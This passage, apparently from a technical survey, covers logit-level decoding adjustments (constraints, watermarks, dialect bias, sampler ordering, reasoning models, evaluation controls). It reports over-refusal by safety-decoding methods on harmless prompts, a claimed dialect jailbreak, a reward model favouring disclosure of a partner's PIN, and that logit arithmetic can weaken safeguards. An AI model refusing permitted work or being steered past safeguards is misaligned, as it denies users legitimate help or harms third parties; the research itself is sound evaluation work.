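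Even consistent rules can leave the sampler with no valid way to continue if it checks only the next token. *ChopChop* (2025) addresses this in a way similar to globally constrained decoding, by keeping a partial answer only if at least one continuation satisfies the rules.

Sometimes valid tokens remain, but the model gives them all a low probability. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) warns that hard rules can steer a model towards programs that are valid but unlike the code it learned from. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports an extreme case. About 5 per cent of runs with the constraint tool XGrammar2 on one programming task reached a 15-minute limit, and in all of them the model was repeating incoherent text. No unconstrained run reached the limit. Adding the paper's tool, CFGZIP, reduced the rate to between 0 and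 0.2 per cent.

A soft signal can make a hard rule more difficult to satisfy. In *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a language model wrote action plans under rules that required steps such as SLEEP and PLUGIN, which never appeared in about 100 million tokens of the model's unconstrained output. A look-ahead model trained to imitate that output gave these steps almost no probability, so it penalised what the rules required. A look-ahead model that treated all tokens as equally likely avoided the problem. A value function trained only on the base model's answers could fail similarly if an operator required a safety warning that the base model never writes.

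An operator can find some contradictions before generating any text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a checker that rejects incompatible instructions, such as a ban on the letter "v" together with a demand for a word that starts with it. Such a checker can't predict clashes with the base model's probabilities, so the sampler also needs a set order for relaxing its rules. It makes sense to loosen the plausibility mask first. In the example, lowering β to 0.04 allows "friendly" again without changing the safety filter. If there is still no plausible token that passes the filter, the sampler can output a fixed refusal.

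### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of tokens that lets someone identify text as machine-written. At each step, the KGW watermark uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens in a way that looks random, then adds a signal, δ, to the logit of every green token. A detector checks whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

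The colours are unrelated to meaning, but they still affect accuracy. Suppose δ is 2, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the model gives a right token a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.10.

| Colours | Share of cases, % | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 62.5 | 0.90 |
| Right green, wrong red | 18.75 | 0.99 |
| Right red, wrong green | 18.75 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.85 |

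An unlucky colouring lowers a probability of 0.90 much more than a lucky one raises it, because it has little room to rise. By the same arithmetic, the chance of refusing a harmful request falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the chance of refusing a harmless one rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) measured how watermarking affects instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Truthfulness fell in every model they tested. It fell more with KGW, which changes the logits, than with the Gumbel watermark, which changes only how the sampler draws tokens.

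The effects on safety differed between models. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it refused more harmless questions. Those refusals rose by 14.2 per cent under KGW and 43.5 per cent under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless questions and gave more unsafe answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also became less safe, while their over-refusal rates hardly changed. The arithmetic above can explain a loss of truthfulness and a rise in both kinds of safety error, but not why Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless questions.

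The Gumbel results are harder to explain. In theory, this watermark leaves the probability of every answer unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so single answers should be as truthful and safe as before. Verma and colleagues suggest that it changes the model's behaviour by restricting the randomness within an answer. The same few preceding tokens always produce the same "random" numbers, so repeated phrases can lead to repeated choices. The results may also depend on which keys the researchers used.

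Their repair, Alignment Resampling, generates two to four watermarked answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. With four answers, every model in the main tests was at least about as truthful as without a watermark. Unsafe answers and over-refusals also became less common. For the Gumbel watermark, the researchers first had to add some real randomness, because the original version always produces the same answer for a given prompt and key.

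Choosing among answers barely affected detection. On Llama, the detector missed 6.5 per cent of KGW-watermarked texts before this repair and 6.4 per cent after it. With Gumbel, the share missed rose from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent.

Picking the best of several watermarked answers compensates for the watermark's damage but doesn't remove it. It would improve an unwatermarked model too, and the comparison gives that model only one attempt. The operator must also pay for the extra answers, and the user can't start reading until the reward model has chosen one. A cheaper option might be to leave the first few tokens unwatermarked, since they largely determine whether a model refuses and the detector would lose only a small part of a long text.

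### Signals that penalise a dialect

A toxicity signal can learn to associate a dialect with abuse. Suppose it scores "ain't" 1 point lower than "isn't" in a harmless sentence. At strength λ = 0.5, the adjustment multiplies the odds of "ain't" against "isn't" by 0.61, and at λ = 3 by 0.05. A small bias in the signal can almost remove a dialect from the output when an operator raises λ.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found this problem in GPT-2, an early language model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, they measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Without adjustment, perplexity was about 3 times as high on the African American English tweets. As they increased the strength of the detoxification method GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400.

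Human judges also compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. Detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style after prompts in African American English. They were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the data used to train the toxicity signals. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. And because many toxic comments attack minorities, a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

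*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports a similar pattern in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, though from filtering its training data rather than changing its logits. Removing toxic documents hurt the model's predictions most on text by or about marginalised groups. Automatic toxicity scores also call for caution, because the scorer rated the filtered model's texts as more toxic after prompts in African American English than after prompts in White-aligned English, while human raters found similar levels.

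Newer signals often come from reward models, which can also be less accurate on dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and in machine translation into African American English. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on the translations on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

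The translations may account for part of the gap, because speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of similar translations at only 3 out of 5. All 17 reward models preferred mainstream English to the translations, but on pairs of texts written by people, 6 preferred mainstream English and 9 preferred African American English. Still, a reward model that is less accurate on a dialect gives speakers of that dialect a weaker safety signal, and the watermark repair would have the same weakness.

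Chat models can also respond differently depending on the identity a user states. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma-3-12B to complete 2,219 sentence openings on subjects such as religion and politics. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when the user claimed to be a white man. Most of these refusals were indirect; for example, the model asked for the full prompt.

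Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing the instruction in dialect reduced refusals to almost zero, but their counts don't support this for African American English. The model gave 630 indirect refusals when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the stated identity. When the instruction was in Singaporean English, the model gave only 16 indirect refusals, fewer than for standard English.

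Neither of these newer studies added a signal to a model's logits, so it is unclear how much current reweighting methods harm dialect speakers. An operator can check for the problem by comparing a signal's scores on sentences that mean the same thing in different dialects. Lowering λ reduces the effect of any gap but also weakens protection against real abuse. Retraining the signal on labels from people who know the dialect is a more lasting fix.

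## Placing the adjustment in a working sampler

Temperature, repetition penalties, truncation and hard masks can each change the effect of the adjustment strength λ, and so can the order in which the sampler applies them. A strength that works well in testing can therefore have a different effect in use.

### Before or after temperature

In the neighbour example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the signal subtracts 2 from the logit of "stupid". At a temperature of 0.5, applying the subtraction before or after temperature scaling makes a large difference.

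| Order | stupid | friendly | tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Signal, then temperature | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Temperature, then signal | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles any adjustment already made to them, so subtracting 2 before the division has the same effect as subtracting 4 after it. In general, an adjustment of strength λ before dividing by temperature τ is equivalent to one of strength λ/τ after it.

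Applying the signal before the temperature is usually better, because the ranking of the tokens is then the same at every temperature. If the signal comes after, a low temperature can outweigh it. At τ = 0.25, the probability of "stupid" would be back at 0.88.

### Truncation, masks and penalties

Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 92 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 5 per cent. A safety signal that adds 5 to the logit of "Sorry" raises that word's probability to 89 per cent. But if top-p truncation with p = 0.9 comes first, only "Sure" is left, and the signal has no effect.

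Contrastive signals still need a plausibility mask applied first, to keep out tokens like "NetMessage". A loose mask can do this without removing "Sorry", which β = 0.01 would keep here but β = 0.1 would remove. A sensible order is therefore a loose mask, the signal, the temperature and then ordinary truncation. Truncation can completely remove a token that the signal only mildly penalized. At λ = 3, for example, the probability of "stupid" falls to 0.09, and top-p with p = 0.9 then removes it.

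Safety filters and format rules should also come before top-p. Otherwise top-p may keep a single token that the filter then blocks.

Repetition penalties are harder to combine with a signal. The usual rule divides a repeated token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive and multiplies it by the penalty if negative, so the effect depends on the size of the logit. Suppose an answer has to repeat a drug's name, and the right name has a logit of 20. A penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 16.7, which more than cancels a factuality signal that adds 2 to the logit. If the operator's code returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the same penalty hardly affects likely tokens, because their log-probabilities are close to zero.

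### The defaults in three open-source programs

vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, documents its order in its source code. Debian's *llama-server* manual page gives the order for llama.cpp, which also runs on ordinary computers. The guide *Sampling parameters* gives it for mistral.rs, another program of this kind. The table leaves out four of llama.cpp's less common steps, which are off by default. Its penalties are also off until the user sets them.

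| Program | Default order |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Hard masks, logit bias, penalties, temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p |
| llama.cpp | Penalties, top-k, top-p, min-p, temperature |
| mistral.rs | Temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, penalties |

The same settings can therefore keep different tokens in different programs. With τ = 2 and p = 0.9, llama.cpp would remove "tall" from the neighbour example, because the other two tokens hold 0.91 of the probability before the temperature flattens the distribution. The other two programs would keep "tall". Users of llama.cpp can change the order with a command-line option.

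Min-p applies the same rule as the plausibility mask. vLLM applies it after the logit bias, to the adjusted probabilities, so it can't stop a contrast from promoting tokens that were unlikely before the adjustment. Anyone who adds a contrast to vLLM has to code a separate mask.

vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains how to install such code. The operator loads it when the server starts and can't add or replace it later, but each request can carry its own settings, such as λ. The code receives the logits and the tokens so far, so a signal from a second model also needs code to run that model.

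vLLM's *Logits Processors* notes that greedy requests can skip any step that never changes the most likely token, so an operator must not label a safety signal as such a step. By default, vLLM also returns log-probabilities from before any adjustment, so an operator who checked them to see whether the signal was working would find no change.

### When the vocabularies differ

Methods that mix two models' scores need a shared vocabulary, but a medical model and a suitable small safe model may come from different families, and a word that is one token for the first may be two for the second. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, get around this by translating the safe model's scores through text:

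1. Take the safe model's 50 most likely next tokens and turn each into text.
2. Split that text into tokens from the other model's vocabulary.
3. If the result is a single token, score it α × (safe model's probability) + (1 − α) × (other model's probability).
4. If the result is several tokens, drop it.
5. Rescale the scores to sum to 1.

When the two models come from different families, the other model's tokenizer splits about 12 per cent of the safe model's tokens into several tokens. One variant of the method keeps the first piece of each split token instead of dropping the token. This raised a mathematics model's refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests from 80.6 to 93.8 per cent.

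The table shows invented probabilities for a harmful request, with α = 0.5.

| | Sure | Sorry | I | Unfortunately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | two tokens |
| Safe model | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 | dropped |

"Sure" is still ahead, so the mixture alone might not prevent a harmful answer. ALIGNBEAM therefore starts three drafts, one from each of the three most likely tokens, and normally uses the mixture for the first six tokens of each. The medical model finishes the drafts alone, a small judge model rates them for harm, and the system returns the safest. Even at α = 0, any token outside the safe model's top 50 gets a score of zero, so the safe model's list acts as a hard mask.

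The main tests paired a 3-billion-parameter safe model with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a finance model, the refusal rate on AdvBench, measured by searching for refusal phrases, rose from 29.6 to 94.8 per cent. The share of answers that a safety classifier labelled safe rose less, from 78.5 to 98.1 per cent, a gain of about 20 points instead of 65. This smaller gain casts doubt on Chawla and colleagues' claim that gains measured by phrase search are a lower bound on the true improvement. Incoherent answers may explain part of the difference, since the classifier counts them as safe.

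The method did little against WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests. For the finance model, the share of answers the classifier judged safe fell from 43.2 to 41.4 per cent. The mixture covers only the opening of each answer, so harmful text can still appear later. The mathematics model often refused and then complied until the researchers extended the mixture to 20 tokens.

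Over-refusal also increased. Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.3 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 11.0. The paper reports a larger rise on XSTest, from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent, but those figures cover all 450 prompts, 200 of which are unsafe, so many of the refusals may be correct.

Accuracy on school mathematics fell by only 0.4 points, but that test used one draft, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the safe model. It doesn't show how much the safer setting would reduce accuracy.

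With Llama-3.1-70B, the same small safe model raised refusals from 16.4 to 87.3 per cent on AdvBench and from 8.2 to 30.2 per cent on OR-Bench-Hard. A small model can therefore guide a much larger one, but it also passes on its excessive caution.

### What each signal costs

A sampler normally runs the base model once per token, and each run is called a forward pass. The table shows how many extra passes each type of signal needs.

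| Signal | Extra forward passes per token |
|---|---|
| Fixed bias, word ban or format mask | None |
| Contrast between layers (DoLa) | None, but extra logit calculations |
| Expert and anti-expert (DExperts) | 2 of a small model |
| Reward for every token (GenARM) | 1 of a reward model per objective |
| Reward model on 10 candidates (ARGS) | 10 of the reward model |
| Two prompts, or with and without a document (ROSE, CAD) | 1 of the full model |
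| Safety-tuned copy (SafeDecoding) | 1 of a full-size model, for two tokens |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with k drafts | k − 1 of the full model |
| ALIGNBEAM with three drafts | 2 of the full model, and up to 3 of the safe model for the first few tokens |

The computation in a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Running two 1.5-billion-parameter models alongside a 32-billion-parameter model therefore adds about 9 per cent to the work, while running the large model on a second prompt doubles it.

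The time users wait can increase by more. Chawla and colleagues found that ALIGNBEAM with three drafts took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unadjusted model, and about twice as long with one draft. Proxy tuning, which uses the difference between two smaller models much as DExperts does, took 4.9 to 5.4 times as long, also with three drafts. Starting each answer with a fixed phrase took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long even though it needs no second model, so the timings must include something besides the extra passes, such as longer answers or inefficient test code.

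Speculative decoding can recover some of the speed. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The sampler accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, q/d), where d is the small model's probability for that token and q is the adjusted probability from the large model. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, q − d) over the vocabulary. The output then follows q exactly, so the speedup doesn't weaken the adjustment.

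However, a strong signal can reduce the speedup. Suppose the small model drafts with the neighbour example's base probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the adjusted ones are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The chance that the sampler accepts a drafted token is the sum of the smaller probability in each base and adjusted pair, or about 0.55. If the small model drafts three tokens at a time and this rate holds throughout, each check produces about 2 tokens on average, instead of the 4 it would produce if the sampler accepted every drafted token. Adding the same signal to the small model's logits would restore full acceptance in this example.

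The drafting model can also supply the signal, which is how Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding and SFAD ran faster than their unadjusted base models. Whether or not the drafting model supplies it, the signal has to cover every drafted position. vLLM passes custom code a separate row of logits for each position.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, so an operator can adjust the reasoning, the answer or both.

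A hard mask can disrupt a model's reasoning. A mask that allows only JSON prevents the model from working through the problem in ordinary prose first. A mask that bans the names of weapons could stop the model from writing that a request is about a weapon and that it should refuse.

Two-phase decoding avoids this by applying the mask only to the answer and not to the reasoning. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, tested it on a task in which models copy a text and label parts of it. The mask starts at the marker that closes the reasoning. If a model skipped the reasoning, that marker would never appear and the mask would never start. For models that can skip it, the first step therefore allows only the marker that opens the reasoning or a valid start to the answer.

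Across six open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, 0.022 per cent of 255,312 outputs broke the rules. In every failure, a reasoning model had used up its token limit or never closed its reasoning. The mask added no measurable time. These results show that the switch between phases reliably produces the right format, but they don't measure safety or truth.

The answer depends on the reasoning, so if the reasoning has already reached a wrong dose, a factuality signal applied only to the answer has to counteract that influence. Applying the signal to the reasoning too could correct the mistake earlier. But a classifier trained on finished answers may score rough reasoning inaccurately, and a safety signal might remove alarming words from the reasoning without changing the plan, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

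In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) did adjust the reasoning, though only for mathematics. They took the logits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, subtracted those of the same model before that training, and added α times the difference to the logits of Qwen2.5-32B. Average accuracy on four sets of problems was 32.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B alone, 33.5 per cent for the small trained model alone, and 41.2 per cent for the combination.

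The result depended heavily on the settings, as these accuracy figures show.

| Setting | AIME 2025, % | AMC 2023, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 8.3 | 57.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 |
| α = 1 | 19.2 | 62.2 |
| α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 |
| α = 1, no warm-up | 17.9 | 50.9 |

The warm-up leaves the first 100 tokens unadjusted, which reduces repetition. The same warm-up wouldn't work for a safety signal on a model that answers directly, because the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses.

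Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 1.1 times the computation of the large model alone, but they consider only parameter counts. On AIME 2025, the average solution also grew from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens, so total computation rose roughly sixfold.

The main experiments with SafeDecoding, CAD and ALIGNBEAM used models that answer directly, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on reasoning models or which part of the output they should adjust. SafeDecoding would at least need a different starting point, since a reasoning model's first two tokens belong to its reasoning. An operator also has to check the temperatures of the reasoning and the answer, which can differ. *SamplingParams*, the documentation for Modular's serving library, lists a separate temperature for the reasoning. If the reasoning temperature is 1 and the answer temperature is 0.5, a signal added to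 the logits before temperature scaling is twice as strong in the answer as in the reasoning.

### Who can adjust the probabilities in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read and change every logit. Customers of hosted models can do only what the company allows, which is often very little for reasoning models.

Microsoft's reference for text completion still describes the logit_bias setting. This fixed bias can block a word, but it can't respond to the text so far, as most safety and factuality signals must. Microsoft's documentation lists both logit_bias and log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, so customers can't read the scores needed for a contrast.

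The request options OpenAI accepts depend on the model and its settings. OpenAI's interface reference includes an option to return log-probabilities, but a post in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message OpenAI returns when such a request is made to a reasoning model. According to a user's table in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the guide *gpt 6 astra* from LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, advises users to leave the temperature unset because OpenAI rejects requests that include it.

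The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safeguards, which may be one reason companies restrict access.

Most of the product uses described in these companies' and programs' documentation concern format and length. Debian's manual page describes options that restrict llama.cpp's output to a grammar or a JSON schema so that other software can read it. Another option sets the bias of the end-of-answer token to minus infinity, so the model keeps writing. vLLM can limit output to a list of allowed tokens, ban particular words and enforce a minimum length.

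## Testing whether the adjustment does what it claims

An adjusted model can score higher on a test of safety or accuracy for reasons unrelated to the signal, as the re-test of DoLa showed. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in a family of contrasts meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in an image, and the controls they used also suit other signals.

### Invented objects in image descriptions

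Some language models accept an image along with text. When such a model describes a photo of a kitchen, it may mention a fridge that isn't there, because kitchens in its training data usually had one. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the original image and again on a copy covered in random noise. The model can see little in the noisy copy, so it should fall back on what kitchens usually contain. The method then lowers the tokens that the noisy copy favours:

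new logit = z_clear + α(z_clear − z_noisy)

A plausibility mask, usually with β = 0.1, removes unlikely tokens. Two related methods build the second run differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that get the least attention from the model.

Two tests are common. POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "Yes" for half of them. CHAIR counts the objects in a model's captions that aren't in the image.

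### Matching the gains without a signal

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found two other explanations for the methods' gains on POPE. The first is a bias towards "Yes". When LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, sees a noisy image, it mostly answers "No", so subtracting the scores from that run pushes the final answer towards "Yes". This helps only if the model was already saying "Yes" too rarely.

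| Questions | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, VCD | "Yes" answers, unadjusted | "Yes" answers, VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images, random objects | 87.1 | 88.6 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| GQA images, misleading objects | 80.9 | 78.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 |

To confirm this, the researchers built two methods that cannot detect invented objects. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the first set of questions, these methods scored 87.6 and 89.6 per cent, about the same as SID (87.9) and VCD (88.6).

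The second explanation is the mask, which removes any token whose probability is less than β times that of the most likely token. When LLaVA was asked whether an image without a phone contained one, it gave "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent. Random sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in 11. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12 per cent, so only "No" remains. Many papers compared a contrast that used the mask with plain sampling that didn't.

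On the GQA questions, the mask alone raised accuracy over plain sampling by 1.4 percentage points, averaged over three models and three kinds of question. VCD raised it by 2.0, SID by 1.2 and ICD by 0.9. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gains to the mask, but this overstates its share of VCD's gain, which is about 70 per cent. With greedy decoding, which the mask can't improve, VCD increased the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6 to 25.4 per cent.

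### Measuring the contrast itself

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the contrast responds to the error in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They took the POPE questions that LLaVA answered with "Yes" (about 260 incorrectly and 3,453 correctly) and measured how far each contrast moved the log-odds of "Yes".

They summarised the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" further away from "Yes" than it does a randomly chosen right one. A useless contrast scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

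| Method | AUC | Average shift, wrong "Yes" | Average shift, right "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's result was indistinguishable from chance, and it pushed 96.5 per cent of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". ICD and SID did better than chance, but ICD's shifts were tiny compared with the model's median lead for "Yes" of 3.16, and SID pushed both groups towards "Yes".

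A score near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a good signal. To rule this out, the researchers made an artificial signal from a classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the object is present. This signal scored 0.88 on the same test.

They then replaced each contrast with its own average, so that every question got the same shift. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.5 per cent and SID's from 85.9 to 86.4, while ICD's fell by 0.1 points. A constant contains no information about any particular image, so the variation between questions was not helping VCD or SID. The best constant reached 86.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding. This comparison slightly favours the constant, because the researchers chose it using the same questions they scored it on.

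The table compares the percentage of captions that mention an invented object under the contrasts, greedy decoding, and the mask alone.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

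Greedy decoding did best on every model. The mask alone beat both contrasts except on LLaVA, where SID was slightly ahead. On LLaVA, the researchers also replaced each contrast with random noise of the same average and spread. The rate was 51.4 per cent when noise replaced VCD and 51.5 when it replaced SID. With 500 images, the standard error of one run is about 2 points, so SID and the noise that replaced it are effectively tied.

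One weaker argument in the paper is that the contrast more often raised than lowered the logits of the invented objects that the models named. But raising an invented object's logit does no harm if the real objects' logits rise more. The sample is also skewed, because the models are more likely to name objects whose logits the contrast has raised.

The paper's figures for the ten most likely candidates at each step avoid the second problem. In all three models, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones, by 0.3 to 0.7 on average, while VCD and ICD barely distinguished the two. SID's contrast therefore contains some information about the image, but not enough to beat greedy decoding.

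### A more favourable benchmark

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that measures this difference between real and invented objects directly. The researchers give a model an image and five candidate objects, only one of which is in the image. They calculate a margin by taking how much the contrast raises the real object's logit and subtracting the average rise for the four invented ones. A positive margin means that the contrast favours the real object. A bias towards "Yes" can't affect the result, and the researchers read the logits before any mask is applied.

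The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 images. In its second run, AvisC, the fourth method, keeps only the parts of the image that get unusually high attention.

| Method | Positive margin, % | Accuracy at α = 1, % | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy at α = 3, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | – | 71.1 | – | – | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 62 | 100 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 135 | 8 | 83.2 |
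| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 288 | 81 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 255 | 15 | 87.2 |

VCD fails here too, but the other three methods improve accuracy. The margins also help explain the effect of raising the strength α. ICD and AvisC nearly always favour the real object, and tripling α made them more accurate. SID makes large corrections in both directions, so tripling α also amplified its mistakes.

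These accuracies come from random sampling, so part of the gain may come from sharper probabilities, which greedy decoding would provide without a contrast. Results can also differ between formats. ICD favoured the real object in 93.6 per cent of these multiple-choice questions, but Bendre and colleagues found almost no such preference in the same model's captions.

AvisC has the best evidence that its adjustment does what it claims. On POPE, it raised the rate of correct "Yes" answers from 74.4 to 76.0 per cent and lowered the rate of false ones from 8.1 to 7.0. A constant shift toward either answer can't do both, because it would move the two rates in the same direction, but a mask that makes sampling nearly greedy can.

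### Controls for any signal

An operator can run the same controls on a safety or factuality signal, with the same prompts and sampler settings throughout.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well as the signal |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding without the signal | The gain may come from avoiding unlikely tokens |
| The mask without the signal | The mask explains the gain |
| The signal's average shift, applied to every prompt | The signal doesn't usefully distinguish between prompts |
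| Random noise of the same size | The signal's choice of tokens doesn't matter |

For a safety signal, the constant shift adds a fixed amount to the scores of the tokens that begin a refusal. If this prevents as many harmful answers as the signal does, with the same number of harmless questions refused, the signal isn't detecting harm.

A random control needs more than one draw. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, each matched in size to the real intervention. Noise can also change behaviour by itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random intervention shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths discussed, so an operator should compare the signal with both the noise and the unadjusted model. The interventions in both papers edit activations, but the same reasoning applies to logits.

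It is also worth testing an artificial signal built from the right answers, as Bendre and colleagues did with their classifier. If even that doesn't improve the score, the test can't show whether the real signal works.

In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) says a document signal needs to be tested with passages that are correct, misleading or missing the answer. Huang also recommends separately measuring faithfulness, correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered. Methods that can go back and rewrite also need to be compared with other methods under the same token or time budget, since they get extra chances to correct a mistake.

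### Refusals and changed answers on harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues for always testing harmless ones too. Testing only ordinary harmless questions can miss needless refusals. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1 per cent of questions on reasoning, mathematics and programming, but they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

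Searching for refusal phrases can badly miscount refusals. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, re-examined 28,000 answers to harmless questions about images. A phrase search had flagged 7,532 as refusals, but labels from a judge model implied only about 138. The defences told the model to consider whether a request was harmful or unethical, and the search counted those words when the model repeated them before answering. The figure of 138 is rough because the judge model was often inconsistent about which answers were refusals, but that can't explain a gap this large.

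Reweighting carries the same risk, as the SafeDecoding tests showed. A judge should therefore read the whole answer and record whether it is a full refusal, a partial refusal or a real answer. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) used these categories and found that over-refusal varied with the combination of defence and model.

Harmless answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. An operator can measure this by running the same questions with and without the signal and counting how many right answers become wrong and how many wrong ones become right. In the CONCOR test, SID produced a net gain of 207 correct answers, but 81 answers that had been right became wrong. The questions should include unrelated tasks, because the signal can lower performance on those too. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports that VCD lowered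 a reasoning model's score on a test of visual mathematics by 0.7 points.

### Choosing the judge and the models

The model that supplies the signal should not also score the result, because any output it wrongly rates highly would count as a success. The evaluation of value-filtered decoding had this weakness.

A different model from the same company may share some of the bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text the judges had written. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another's conversations about images, and all of them favoured their own, by 2.6 points out of 100 on average and 12.9 at most. Changing the judge moved a score about as much as changing the model under test.

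*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, measures self-preference by comparing judges' scores. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and other models' answers 6, while the other judges give the same two groups 7.5 and 6. The gaps are 2 and 1.5, so the first judge's self-preference is 0.5. Subtracting the gaps removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and any real difference in quality. *CoEval* (2026) takes a simpler approach and excludes every judge from the same company as the model under test. This changed scores by at most 0.016 and left the rankings the same, so the precaution doesn't always matter. People should still check a sample of answers, because judges from different companies can make the same mistake.

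Tests on one model family are also unreliable, because the same method can perform very differently on another. ICD favoured the real object for 93.6 per cent of images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but for only 5.6 per cent with InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B. It cut InstructBLIP's accuracy from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent. The four models in CONCOR have 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show which methods would help the strongest current systems.

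### Refusal and compliance, token by token

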